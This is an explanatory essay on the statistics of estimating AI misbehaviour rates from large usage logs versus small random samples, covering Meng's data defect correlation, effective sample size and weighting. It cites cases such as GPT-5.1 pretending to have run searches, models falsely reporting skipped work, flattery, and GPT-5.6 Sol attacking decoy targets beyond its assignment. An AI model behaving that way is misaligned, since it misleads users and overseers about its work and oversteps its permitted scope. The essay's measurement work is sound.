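# Large usage logs and small random samples as evidence about how AI models behave

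## What the logs record and what they are used to claim

Companies that run AI chat services store many of their conversations with users, and safety teams use these logs to estimate how often a model misbehaves, for example by flattering people, claiming to have done work it skipped, or helping with something it should refuse. Because there are too many transcripts for a team to read, a second AI model usually checks them against written criteria, and the team publishes the share it flags. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe kind, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams,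 Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to study how well a developer can forecast a new model's misbehaviour.

Survey statisticians have good reason to doubt that numbers of that size settle the matter. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), Xiao-Li Meng used a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate that answers from 2.3 million people, one percent of eligible voters, would measure support for Donald Trump about as accurately as a simple random sample of 400. The larger sample would do no better because Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice, a link Meng expresses as a "data defect correlation" of roughly −0.005.

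An analyst can learn less about an AI model from ten million logged conversations than from a few hundred drawn at random. It takes surprisingly little for this to happen, though much depends on how common the behaviour being studied is and how much of the traffic the log holds.

### An invented service

Suppose 100 million people each hold ten conversations with a chat service in a month, for a total of one billion. Each conversation contains five replies from the model, and in 200 million conversations exactly one reply flatters the user. A log that analysts may use contains ten million of the one billion conversations. The log's sampling fraction, f, is the number of recorded conversations divided by the number that took place, which here is 1%.

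A *unit* is the thing an analyst grades and counts, here a conversation. The *target population* is every unit that a claim is about, here all one billion conversations of that month. *Prevalence* is the share of the target population that shows the behaviour, so the prevalence of flattery is 20%. This is a fixed number that an analyst could find by grading every conversation without error. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) takes the same approach to AI evaluation. One advantage of this approach is that it needs no theory of where conversations come from.

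Analysts can't read everything, so they take a sample. Statistics Canada's *Sampling* defines a *probability sample* as one in which every unit has a known and positive chance of selection. In a *simple random sample*, the most basic kind, every possible set of n units has the same chance of being drawn. The sample can be tiny relative to the population, because precision usually depends more on the number of units drawn than on the fraction of the population they make up. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful from a well-stirred pot is enough whatever the size of the pot.

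A *convenience sample* consists of whatever was easy to collect. Its units' chances of inclusion are unknown and may be very unequal. Unequal chances would do no harm if they were known. For example, if a statistician knows that long conversations were twice as likely to enter the sample, each one can count for half. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, a critical review of methods for such data, adds that correcting the sample's bias requires outside information about the target population. A usage log is normally a convenience sample, even when it is very large and a computer collected it without anyone choosing what went in.

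### Replies, conversations and users

Readers need to know what a percentage is a percentage of before they can ask how accurate it is. On the invented service, flattery occurs in 20% of conversations but only 4% of replies, or 200 million of the five billion. The share of users who are flattered depends on how those conversations are distributed. If flattery is independent of who is talking, a user with ten conversations has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of never being flattered, about 11%, so 89% of users are flattered that month. If the same amount of flattery goes entirely to 20 million users, who are flattered in every conversation, the share is 20%.

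Published figures also differ depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Using the company's usage figures, Gizmodo converted these to about 560,000 people and 1.8 million of some 18 billion weekly messages. That is about three such messages per affected person, in a week when the average user sent more than twenty. The ratio is very rough, because a rounded 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicidal intent they are 0.15% and 0.05%, but these two figures also use different definitions, since the user figure counts only explicit indicators and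 the message figure includes implicit ones.

A rate per conversation from one laboratory should not be plotted on the same chart as a rate per reply from another. Sharma and colleagues count conversations, while Williams and colleagues grade only the final reply in each sampled exchange and report rates per 100,000 replies. Both units may miss some behaviours. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, and a dependence that builds up over forty separate chats might not be visible in any one of them.

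The unit affects precision as well. Five replies from one conversation tend to resemble one another, so they hold less information than five replies from five conversations. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* illustrates this with a survey of school sports. Pupils at one school tend to play the sports it has facilities for, so it is usually better to visit many small groups than a few large ones. An analyst who counts every reply as independent evidence will report too narrow a margin of error, even if the draw was random.

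### Bias, variance and the margin of error

Suppose that the invented service's log slightly over-represents flattering conversations, perhaps because people who let the company keep their data are more likely to enjoy compliments. A flattering conversation has an 11 in 1,000 chance of reaching the log, and any other conversation has a 9.75 in 1,000 chance. This small difference puts 2.2 million flattering conversations and 7.8 million others into the log, so an analyst who grades them all reports that 22% are flattering.

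An estimate can miss the truth in two ways. *Bias* is the average error over many repetitions of the same procedure, and here it is 2 percentage points. *Variance* measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average from one repetition to the next, and its square root is the standard error. *Mean squared error* is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, which puts both kinds of miss into a single number:

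$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Compare the log with a simple random sample of 400 conversations from the full billion:

| | Log of 10 million | Random sample of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate (truth: 20%) | 22% | 20% |
| Bias, in points | 2 | 0 |
| Standard error, in points | 0.013 | 2 |
| Mean squared error, in squared points | 4.0002 | 4 |
| Usual 95% margin of error, in points | ±0.026 | ±3.9 |

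The estimate from the ten million logged conversations has the same mean squared error as one from a random sample of 400. A random sample of 1,000 would give a clearly more accurate estimate.

The last row is the one that misleads people. An analyst with the log would publish 22%, give or take 0.03 points, and the truth lies nearly eighty margins away. An analyst with the random sample would publish a vague figure whose interval contains the truth about 95 times in 100. The standard formula for the margin explains the difference:

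$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share observed in the sample and n is the number of units. The formula measures sampling variation on the assumption that the units were drawn at random. It doesn't account for how they were actually selected, so it would give the same margin for a random sample and a set of complaints with the same p̂ and n. If the log grew to 100 million conversations with the same slight skew, the margin would shrink to under 0.01 percentage points, but the bias would still be 2 points.

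Pollsters know this problem. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues point out in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* that reported margins of error typically capture only sampling variability. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a series on a Columbia University statistics blog, lists the problems that an ideal calculation assumes are absent: people the poll could not reach, people who did not answer, wrong answers and wrong statistical models. The equivalents for AI logs are conversations outside the log, conversations nobody graded, and mistakes by the grader. The error bars that Williams and colleagues draw around their misbehaviour rates also capture only sampling variability, since they show one standard error calculated from the sample size. They are correct for that purpose but do not show the total uncertainty.

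### From traffic to a published figure

On the invented service, 990 million conversations never reach the usable log. Users deleted some, business contracts put others off limits, and the company discarded many after a few days. The log contains 2.2 million flattering conversations. Prevalence across the whole service would be 0.22% if none of the missing conversations contained flattery and 99.22% if all of them did. Narrowing that range requires assuming that the missing conversations resemble the recorded ones, which may be reasonable but can't be confirmed from the log.

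Random sampling inside the log does not help with this. If an analyst draws 1,000 logged conversations at random and has experts grade them carefully, the sample still represents only the log, so it estimates the log's 22%. Drawing more conversations brings the estimate closer to 22%, and grading all ten million gives exactly 22%. I suspect much of the misplaced confidence in log studies starts with the phrase "random sample of conversations", which is accurate but which readers can easily take to mean all conversations with the model.

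One honest way to handle missing groups is to limit the claim to the groups the data covers. Statistics Canada left the northern territories out of the target population of a 2006 household survey because the survey covered them only every second year. Williams and colleagues similarly describe their production estimates as most representative of a "filtered slice" of traffic, after leaving out business customers and several other groups. A claim about part of a population can be sound, but it becomes unsound when someone repeats it as if it covered the whole.

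Some stored traffic is never graded. Expert graders are expensive, so a team may label only 50,000 of the ten million logged conversations. If the team picks them at random, the sampling error is about a third of a percentage point either way. But Kawano and colleagues observe that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. A flattery rate measured among complaints describes only those complaints. The team can't detect this problem by studying its labels more closely, because they contain no information about the unlabelled conversations.

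Even a very large study's findings can depend on this kind of selection. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. They measured that trend in conversations on which users had submitted feedback, a different source from the 1.5 million conversations behind their main prevalence figures. The researchers note that the mix of people giving feedback may have shifted. The apparent rise could reflect a change in Claude, in its users, or only in who gives feedback.

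Even a complete log contains no future traffic. If the invented service recorded and graded all one billion conversations without error, it could calculate that month's prevalence exactly, but it would have no record of next month's model, a tool that launches in the spring, or the users a new tool attracts. Williams and colleagues partly address this by having an unreleased model write new replies to old conversations, which replaces the model but leaves the users' side unchanged. They say their forecasts are conditional on the traffic they sampled, which could change with new applications, world events and seasonal habits, among other things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly treats the result of a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff as a signal about internal risk rather than a direct measure of safety among outside customers, whose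 work differs.

### Finding a case and counting cases

Logs are still useful, because people use them to answer two different questions. One is whether a behaviour happens at all. A single verified case is enough to answer this, and how it was found hardly matters. In "calculator hacking", for example, GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. One clear transcript of this shows that the model does it. A skewed sample can even help in finding such behaviours, so user complaints are a sensible place to start looking.

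The other is how often the behaviour happens. A sample skewed towards problem cases makes the behaviour easier to find but distorts its measured frequency. OpenAI's system card includes a factual accuracy test built from conversations that users had flagged for errors, and OpenAI warns that the error rates "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production". OpenAI's mental health work also used a skewed sample. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 met the desired standard 92% of the time, against 27% for its predecessor. That is good evidence of improvement on hard cases, but it does not show that 8% of ordinary mental health conversations go wrong, and OpenAI does not suggest that it does.

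Failing to find a case is much weaker evidence than finding one. In one test for the system card, OpenAI planted decoy targets around very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model struggling with them would attack something outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI notes that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. A sample can also miss a failure because the failure is rare. One that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random million, and about a 63% chance of appearing in a random ten million. But the invented service's log is not a random sample, and it would never show a failure that happens only to business customers whose contracts keep their conversations out of it.

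## How a small correlation shrinks the value of a large sample

The ten million logged conversations on the invented service gave about as accurate an estimate of flattery as 400 random ones would, because flattering conversations were slightly more likely to be recorded. Meng gives an equation for the exact error that this kind of selection bias causes in an average. An analyst can use it to calculate how many random conversations would be as informative as a log, but someone has to estimate the size of the bias first, which is the hard part.

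### Where the error comes from

Each conversation in the target population has two values, G and R. G is the quantity the analyst wants to average. For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, G is 1 if the conversation shows it and 0 otherwise, so the average of G over all N conversations is the prevalence. R is 1 if the conversation reached the log and 0 otherwise, so its average over the same N conversations is the sampling fraction f.

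Write E( ) for a plain average over all N conversations. Multiplying G by R sets every unrecorded conversation to zero, so the average of G inside the log is E(RG) divided by E(R). The error is that figure minus the true average:

$$\text{error} = \frac{E(RG)}{E(R)} - E(G) = \frac{E(RG) - E(R)\,E(G)}{E(R)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

The difference E(RG) − E(R)E(G) is the definition of a covariance. It is positive when conversations with high G reach the log more often than others. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and because R takes only the values 0 and 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). With ρ for the correlation between R and G, and σ for the standard deviation of G, the error becomes

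$$\text{error} = \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma}{f} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the data defect correlation. The middle factor depends only on the fraction of the population in the log. It is about 10 for a 1% log, 1 for a 50% log, and 0 for a complete one. The last factor, σ, measures how much the conversations differ. If they were all alike, σ would be 0 and a single conversation would be enough.

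Ten conversations are enough to check this by hand. Suppose four of them contain flattery, and the log holds five of the ten, including three with flattery. The flattery rate is 60% in the log and 40% across all ten, so the error is 20 points. The covariance is 3/10 − (5/10)(4/10) = 0.1, and dividing by f = 0.5 gives 0.2. Multiplying the three factors gives the same result, since ρ is 0.41, the middle factor is 1 and σ is 0.49.

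The identity requires no assumptions about how those five conversations got into the log. Its right-hand side is the left-hand side rewritten, so it holds for a random sample, a set of complaints, or the records that survived a disk failure. *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data* (Meng, 2022) contrasts this with the usual split into bias and variance, which averages over imagined repetitions of the recording and so needs a probability model of how conversations reach the log.

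The framework has two conditions: every recorded unit must belong to the target population, and every recorded value must be correct. Meng (2022) sets them out in *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, which also traces the covariance step to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross. A usage log could fail the first condition if it contained test conversations by the company's own staff, and it fails the second whenever the grader makes mistakes. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to a study of vaccination surveys, objects that a framework with these conditions leaves out every survey error except sampling bias. The objection is fair. An analyst who calculates ρ from the total error will include the grader's mistakes in it and wrongly attribute them to selection.

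An analyst can't estimate ρ from the log alone, because R equals 1 for every conversation in it and a constant can't correlate with anything. Meng argues that no method can get around this. If someone could estimate ρ well from the log alone, they could use the identity to calculate the error and subtract it, which would give the truth from any sample, however skewed. To learn ρ, an analyst needs information from outside the log, such as an election result or a random sample of all the traffic.

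### What random sampling controls

A simple random sample also has a data defect correlation, since chance alone will favour one kind of conversation or another. It is just extremely small. The textbook variance of the average of a simple random sample is

$$\frac{1-f}{n}\cdot\frac{N}{N-1}\,\sigma^2$$

Squaring the identity and averaging over all possible draws gives the same quantity in another form, E[ρ²] × ((1−f)/f) × σ². Setting the two equal, and using n = fN, leaves

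$$E[\rho^2] = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

Under random sampling, the expected ρ² doesn't depend on n or σ, so it is the same for a draw of 100 conversations as for a draw of 100 million, whatever behaviour is being measured. On a service with a billion conversations, the typical size of ρ is about 0.00003.

This is also why a pollster can ignore the size of the country. For a small sample, the middle factor of the identity is close to √(N/n), and random sampling makes ρ about 1/√N. When these are multiplied, N cancels, leaving the familiar error of σ/√n. With any other way of collecting data, there is no particular reason to expect ρ to shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Meng calculates that, for the 137 million people who voted in the 2016 US presidential election, a self-selected sample would need a ρ of about 0.00008 to match random sampling, and says that reaching this without intervention would take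 a miracle. Self-selection would produce a ρ that small if each person flipped a coin to decide whether to respond, but people don't decide that way.

### How many random conversations a log is worth

To find the effective sample size, set the log's mean squared error equal to that of a simple random sample. The log's is ρ²σ²(1−f)/f. A simple random sample of m conversations from a very large population has a mean squared error of σ²/m. The σ² cancels, and

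$$n_{\text{eff}} = m \approx \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}$$

Strictly, ρ² here is an average over repetitions of the recording, but for a large population it barely varies between repetitions. The exact formula also includes a correction that keeps the answer from exceeding N, which matters only when ρ is almost zero.

The flattery log had a ρ of 0.005, about the same size as the one Meng found for Trump's supporters. Holding ρ at that value while the log takes in more of the billion conversations gives these results:

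| Share of traffic in the log | Conversations in the log | Worth in random conversations | Error at 50% prevalence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 404 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 100 million | 4,444 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 500 million | 40,000 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 900 million | 360,000 | 0.08 |

What matters is therefore the share of all the conversations that the log contains. A log of ten million conversations is poor evidence about a billion but would be excellent evidence about eleven million. Even in the last row, the effective sample is more than 99.9% smaller than the nominal one, but this makes little practical difference, because 360,000 random conversations would be plenty for almost any purpose and an error of 0.08 points is too small to change a decision.

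Meng's work on the identity began when an agency asked whether to trust a 5% survey sample or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. A company faces the same choice between using its log and drawing 1,000 conversations at random from all its traffic. A log holding 80% of traffic gives the smaller mean squared error as long as ρ stays below about 0.063. If the log holds only 1% of traffic, ρ has to stay below 0.0032, which is one-twentieth of the limit for the larger log.

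These comparisons use an ideal random sample as the benchmark. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) specifies that the 400 voters who match 2.3 million all respond "fully and truthfully", and no pollster has ever had such a sample. An AI company can come closer because sampling stored conversations involves no nonresponse. A random draw from its complete traffic can come close to the ideal, provided the company is able and allowed to draw from all of it.

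### Ten million conversations worth forty-nine

The second behaviour on the invented service is the model reporting that it finished a task it skipped. Suppose this happens in 10% of the month's conversations, or 100 million. Suppose also that such a conversation is 1.5 times as likely to reach the log as any other, perhaps because people who set the model long tasks more often leave data sharing switched on. This 1.5 is the *recording ratio*, k. With ten million conversations in the log, the chance of being recorded is 1.43% for a conversation with a false report and 0.95% for any other.

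Out of every 100 conversations, 10 show the behaviour, and each of them counts one and a half times over. The logged rate is therefore 15 out of 105:

$$\text{logged rate} = \frac{kp}{1+(k-1)p} = \frac{0.15}{1.05} \approx 14.3\%$$

Here p is the true prevalence. The error is 4.3 points, σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and the middle factor for a 1% log is 9.95. Dividing the error by both σ and the middle factor gives a ρ of 0.014. With this ρ, the ten million conversations have an effective sample size of 49.

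For behaviours that are either present or absent, Meng offers a shortcut that skips the correlation. If Δ is the difference between the two chances of being recorded, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{(f/\Delta)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Here Δ is 0.476 percentage points, f/Δ is 2.1, and 2.1² divided by 0.09 is again 49. An engineer who knows the logging system may find it easier to guess Δ or the recording ratio than a correlation.

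A correlation of 0.014, which most fields would treat as negligible, can reflect a large preference in what gets recorded. When a log holds 1% of traffic, R is 0 for nearly everything, and a variable that rarely changes can't correlate strongly with a common behaviour even when the preference is large. In this log, a preference of 50% produces a ρ of 0.014. At 50% prevalence, a ρ of 0.005 corresponds to a recording ratio of about 1.1. Preferences of that size can arise simply because people who share data use the product a bit differently from people who don't.

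An analyst who graded all ten million conversations would publish a rate of 14.29%, with a 95% margin of error of 0.02 points. The true rate is 4.3 points away, or 387 of the analyst's standard errors. The formula for the margin divides by the square root of ten million, but the estimate is only as accurate as one from 49 random conversations, which would have a margin of more than 8 points either way.

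### The dispute over the paradox

Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Its effect is easiest to see if the analyst grades only some of the log. Suppose the analyst draws conversations at random from the ten million and calculates the usual 95% interval for each sample size:

| Logged conversations graded | Typical margin, in points | Chance that the interval contains the true 10% | Share of mean squared error due to bias |
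|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.9 | about 80% | 60% |
| 400 | ±3.4 | about 30% | 86% |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | about 2% | 94% |
| 10 million | ±0.02 | essentially zero | nearly 100% |

The bias is 4.3 points in every row. The interval from 100 conversations is wide enough to include the true value most of the time, more or less by accident, but the interval from 1,000 almost never includes it. Meng notes the irony that the noise in a small sample keeps people from being completely misled.

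Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, accepted the warning about data quality but did not see a paradox in it. Meng and several colleagues had written that small biases "are compounded as sample size increases" in large vaccination surveys. Gelman objected that a smaller survey of the same kind would have been just as biased, so "persist" would be more accurate. Shiro Kuriwaki, one of the colleagues, conceded that "persist" was exactly right and explained that the bias compounds only in the sense that it makes up a growing share of the total error. Meng replied that the word "paradox" describes a mistaken intuition, as it does in Simpson's paradox, where a trend that appears in every subgroup can reverse when the groups are pooled. People expect more data to make their estimates more accurate, and shrinking error bars reinforce that expectation.

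The two sides agree on the mathematics, and the table supports both descriptions. Gelman's wording is safer, though, because "compounded" can mislead. Someone who heard that large samples magnify bias might throw away nine tenths of a log, which would widen the margin of error without reducing the bias. Gelman also remarked that small datasets can be badly biased. A hundred conversations that a reviewer picked because they looked interesting have no advantage over ten million that users chose to share.

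### When the log grows, and when the service grows

Near-complete logs avoided this problem only because ρ stayed at 0.005 while f rose, but ρ may rise too. Suppose the company multiplies everyone's chance of being recorded by the same factor, so that the log holds half of all traffic. The recording ratio is still 1.5, so the logged rate is still 14.3%, because the formula for that rate contains neither f nor n. The log is still worth 49 random conversations because ρ has risen from 0.014 to 0.14, which cancels the benefit of the extra data.

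This can't continue all the way to a complete log. At a recording ratio of 1.5 and a prevalence of 10%, the chance of recording a conversation with the behaviour reaches 100% when the log holds 70% of traffic, and the ratio has to fall after that. A log with 90% of traffic would overestimate the most if it included every conversation with the behaviour. It would then show 11.1% and be as accurate as a random sample of 729 conversations. The log could underestimate by much more. If the missing 10% were exactly the conversations with the behaviour, the log would show none. So a team with a 90% log still needs to ask what is in the other 10%, particularly if one contract or product accounts for most of it.

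The same doubt applies to calculations of how much data would make up for poor quality. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, calculates that a survey of the 2024 US presidential election would have needed about 130,000 respondents in Pennsylvania to be as accurate as a random sample of 1,000. That is more than twice the number it interviewed in the whole country. The calculation assumes that ρ would have stayed the same as respondents were added. If the added respondents had instead been like the existing ones, with the same recording ratio, they would not have helped much unless the sample grew to include a large part of the electorate.

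Growth in the population raises a similar question. Dividing the error in the identity by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size gives a strikingly short result:

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{random-sample standard error}} = \rho\,\sqrt{N-1}$$

The sample size has dropped out and the population size has come back. Meng calls this the *law of large populations*: among studies with the same average ρ, as long as it isn't zero, the error relative to a random sample grows with the square root of N. It is tempting to conclude that a service with more users gets worse estimates from its logs. Whether it does depends on what stays the same as the service grows. Suppose the invented service grows from one billion conversations a month to four billion:

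| | Recording ratio | ρ | Logged rate (truth: 10%) | Error in random-sample standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 1 billion, 10 million logged | 1.5 | 0.014 | 14.3% | 454 |
| 4 billion, 40 million logged | 1.5 | 0.014 | 14.3% | 908 |
| 4 billion, 10 million logged, same ratio | 1.5 | 0.007 | 14.3% | 452 |
| 4 billion, 10 million logged, same ρ | 2.06 | 0.014 | 18.6% | 908 |

When the log grows along with the service, the relative error doubles, as the law predicts, but the estimate stays the same. The relative error doubles because the comparison is with a random sample as large as the log, and 40 million random conversations give twice the precision of ten million. If the log stays at ten million and people's habits stay the same, ρ halves, which cancels the increase the law predicts for a fixed ρ. The estimate gets worse only in the last row, where ρ stays fixed while the log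 becomes a smaller part of the traffic. That would require three billion more conversations elsewhere to raise the recording ratio from 1.5 to 2.06. Growth can change the ratio by changing who uses a service, but it could as easily lower it.

Roderick Little, another survey statistician, raised essentially this objection in 2023. Ricottone, in *The “Law of Large Populations” Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift*, a set of reading notes named after Little's article, records the argument that ρ is no universal constant and must vary with the population size if everything else stays the same. Little prefers to write the bias as

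$$\text{bias} = (1-f) \times (\text{average in the log} - \text{average outside it})$$

In the example, the averages are 14.29% and 9.96%, and 0.99 times the difference is 4.3 points. This calculation is as exact as Meng's identity, but its inputs are easier to picture. A product manager is more likely to have an opinion about whether unlogged conversations show the behaviour 10% or 14% of the time than about a correlation of 0.014.

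Election data don't settle whether ρ or the recording ratio is more stable. Meng found that the relative error in Trump's 2016 vote share grew across states at close to the square root of the number of voters, and Chooi found the same for most versions of the 2024 data. But the 2024 survey reached a similar fraction of voters in every state, between 0.02% and 0.05%. When states differ mainly in size and f is nearly constant, a constant recording ratio and a constant ρ predict almost the same pattern. A test would need populations where f varied widely.

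When reasoning about how AI logs grow, it seems better to hold the recording ratio fixed than ρ, since the ratio describes what users and logging systems do. ρ probably isn't even stable across behaviours. If the share of conversations with skipped tasks rose from 10% to 30% and recording didn't change, with the ratio still at 1.5, ρ would rise from 0.014 to 0.020.

### What weighting can repair

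Survey organisations rarely publish raw averages. They give more weight to the kinds of people their sample is short of, and an AI company can do the same with conversations. Meng extends the identity to cover this:

$$\text{error} = \tilde\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f+CV^2}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The new correlation, ρ̃, is between G and the *weighted* recording indicator, which equals a conversation's weight if it is in the log and 0 otherwise. CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights among logged conversations, meaning their standard deviation divided by their mean. Weighting helps if it makes ρ̃ much smaller than ρ. But unequal weights also make CV positive, which always increases the middle factor. With a CV of 1, this increase alone would halve the effective size of a 1% log and cut that of a 90% log to one eleventh.

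Suppose that programmers hold 20% of conversations on the invented service but about 30% of those in the log, and that the model falsely reports finished work in 30% of their conversations and 5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 10%. Suppose also that, within each group, a conversation with a false report is 1.2 times as likely to reach the log as one without. Together, the overrepresentation of programmers and the selection within each group produce the same logged rate as before, 14.3%.

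The company knows how many conversations programmers hold, so it weights theirs back down to 20%. This lowers the estimate to 11.5% and removes nearly two thirds of the error. The weights add little variance, since their CV² is only about 0.05. But weighting doesn't correct for the preference inside each group, which leaves an error of 1.5 points. With that error, the log of ten million conversations is about as accurate as a random sample of 380, up from 49 before weighting.

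The standard formula for weighted surveys, Leslie Kish's effective sample size (n/(1 + CV²)), gives a very different result here, about 9.6 million. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the two measures differ because Kish's reflects the variance that unequal weights add but not any remaining selection bias. It is a sound measure of the precision lost to weighting, but people are wrong to read it as the amount of information left.

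Most weighting methods assume that response is independent of the outcome within each group, according to a discussion in *Survey Statistics* of Michael Bailey's proposal to rebuild polling around Meng's equation. In this example, weighting would have recovered 10% if that assumption had held for both programmers and everyone else. An analyst can make the assumption more plausible by using finer groups, such as country, account type and conversation length, but can't check it from the log alone.

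Matching a random sample of ten million would require cutting ρ by 99.8%, from 0.014 to about 0.00003. Meng doubts that any existing weighting scheme comes close to this for large populations, because the weights are estimates. The ideal weight is one divided by the conversation's chance of being recorded, so when that chance is small, a small error in estimating it can make the weight far too large or too small. If a type of conversation has a 1% chance of reaching the log and the analyst's model puts it at 0.1%, each recorded conversation of that type will count as 1,000 conversations instead of 100.

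Removing only part of the correlation is often enough, however. Effective sample size is proportional to 1/ρ², so a 20% cut in ρ raises it by more than half, and a 90% cut would make the log in the example worth 4,900 random conversations, which is enough for many safety questions. But the interval looks equally narrow whether an analyst has removed 90% of the correlation or 10%, so the analyst can't tell which without some outside truth to compare with.

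Modelling is a second way to reduce the correlation. Meng observes in the 2022 comment that a correlation vanishes if either of its two variables becomes constant. Weighting brings the recording variable closer to constant by evening out each conversation's weight multiplied by its chance of inclusion. Modelling works on the behaviour variable instead. A statistician predicts the behaviour from features available for all traffic, averages the predictions over the whole population, and uses the log only to correct for prediction errors. If those errors don't depend on which conversations were recorded, the bias disappears. "Doubly robust" methods combine weighting and modelling, and give a valid answer if either the weights or the predictions are right. But both can be wrong in the same direction if users share conversations for reasons that no recorded feature captures.

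A third option is to discard data deliberately. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) adapts an older technique, inverse sampling, to large datasets with selection bias. Meng explores a related scheme for cases where the direction of the bias is clear but its size is uncertain. In his illustration, an earlier survey recorded 6% of the people who would answer yes and 4% of those who would answer no, a ratio of 1.5. For a new survey in which 60% say yes, an analyst might believe the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.8. Keeping all the no answers and a random 70% of the yes answers would then reduce the error without much risk of overcorrecting.

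In the skipped-tasks example, the analyst can bring the rate back to exactly 10% by keeping two thirds of the logged conversations that show the behaviour and all of the others. This works only if the analyst knows that the ratio is 1.5. If the analyst knows only that it lies between 1.2 and 1.8, the corrected prevalence could be anything from 8.5% to 12.2%, and grading more of the log won't narrow that range. A simple random sample of 1,000 conversations gives a 95% interval about as wide, and it requires no guess about the ratio.

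## Why rare behaviours change the arithmetic

The random sample of 1,000 compared well with the log because false reports were common, appearing in one conversation in ten. Many of the failures that worry safety teams are much rarer. Suppose the model on the invented service helps with a dangerous request in one conversation in 100,000. That is 10,000 conversations a month, but a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing any of them. A log of ten million would contain about a hundred if it recorded them at the same rate as other conversations.

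### How a tiny ρ can hide every case

When a behaviour is either present or absent, ρ can't take every value between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 would require the log to consist of exactly the conversations with the behaviour, which is impossible when the log holds ten million conversations and only 10,000 show it. Meng gives the possible range, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, in terms of two odds. Write O for p/(1−p), the odds that a conversation shows the behaviour, and D for (1−f)/f, the odds that it is missing from the log. Then

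$$-\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{D}{O}},\ \sqrt{\frac{O}{D}}\right\}\ \le\ \rho\ \le\ \min\left\{\sqrt{OD},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{OD}}\right\}$$

For dangerous help and a 1% log, ρ has to lie between about −0.0003 and 0.03. At the upper limit, the log contains all 10,000 cases, and the logged rate is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. At the lower limit, it contains none, though an analyst would probably be pleased with a ρ of −0.0003 because it is about a sixteenth of the value Meng found for Trump's supporters.

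Dividing the error identity by p explains why:

$$\frac{\text{error}}{p} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The last factor is 1 at 50% prevalence, 3 at 10%, and 316 at 1 in 100,000. With a 1% log, a ρ of 0.005 would make the estimate too high by a twentieth for a 50% behaviour, but nearly 17 times the truth for a 1-in-100,000 behaviour. Judging whether a ρ is small therefore requires knowing the prevalence, which is another reason to think in recording ratios.

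### A log worth four cases

Suppose the recording ratio k is 1.5 again. When p is small, the logged rate kp/(1+(k−1)p) is very close to kp, so the error is about (k−1)p. The variance σ² is p(1−p), which is very close to p. The effective sample size is the variance divided by the squared error:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{p}{(k-1)^2p^2} = \frac{1}{p\,(k-1)^2}$$

The log becomes worth more random conversations as the behaviour gets rarer, even though the skew in recording stays the same:

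| Prevalence | ρ for a 1% log | Worth in random conversations | Average number of cases in that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.014 | 49 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 408 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.0016 | about 4,000 | 4 |
| 0.001% | 0.00016 | about 400,000 | 4 |

The last column barely changes because the effective sample size multiplied by p is about 1/(k−1)², which does not depend on p. A random sample that contains four cases on average has a standard error of about half the true rate, because the relative error of a count is roughly one divided by its square root. The log's estimate is also off by half the true rate. At a recording ratio of 1.1, the log would be as accurate as a random sample with 100 cases on average, and at a ratio of 2, it would be as accurate as a sample with one.

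The formula accounts only for bias, so it fails when the log contains very few cases. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, the log contains about 150 cases, and chance lowers the log's value only slightly, to that of about 380,000 random conversations. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in ten million, the log would contain only one or two cases. The formula then gives a value of 40 million random conversations, which is more than the log contains, and the real figure is about six million. For a behaviour that rare, the small number of cases is a bigger problem than selection.

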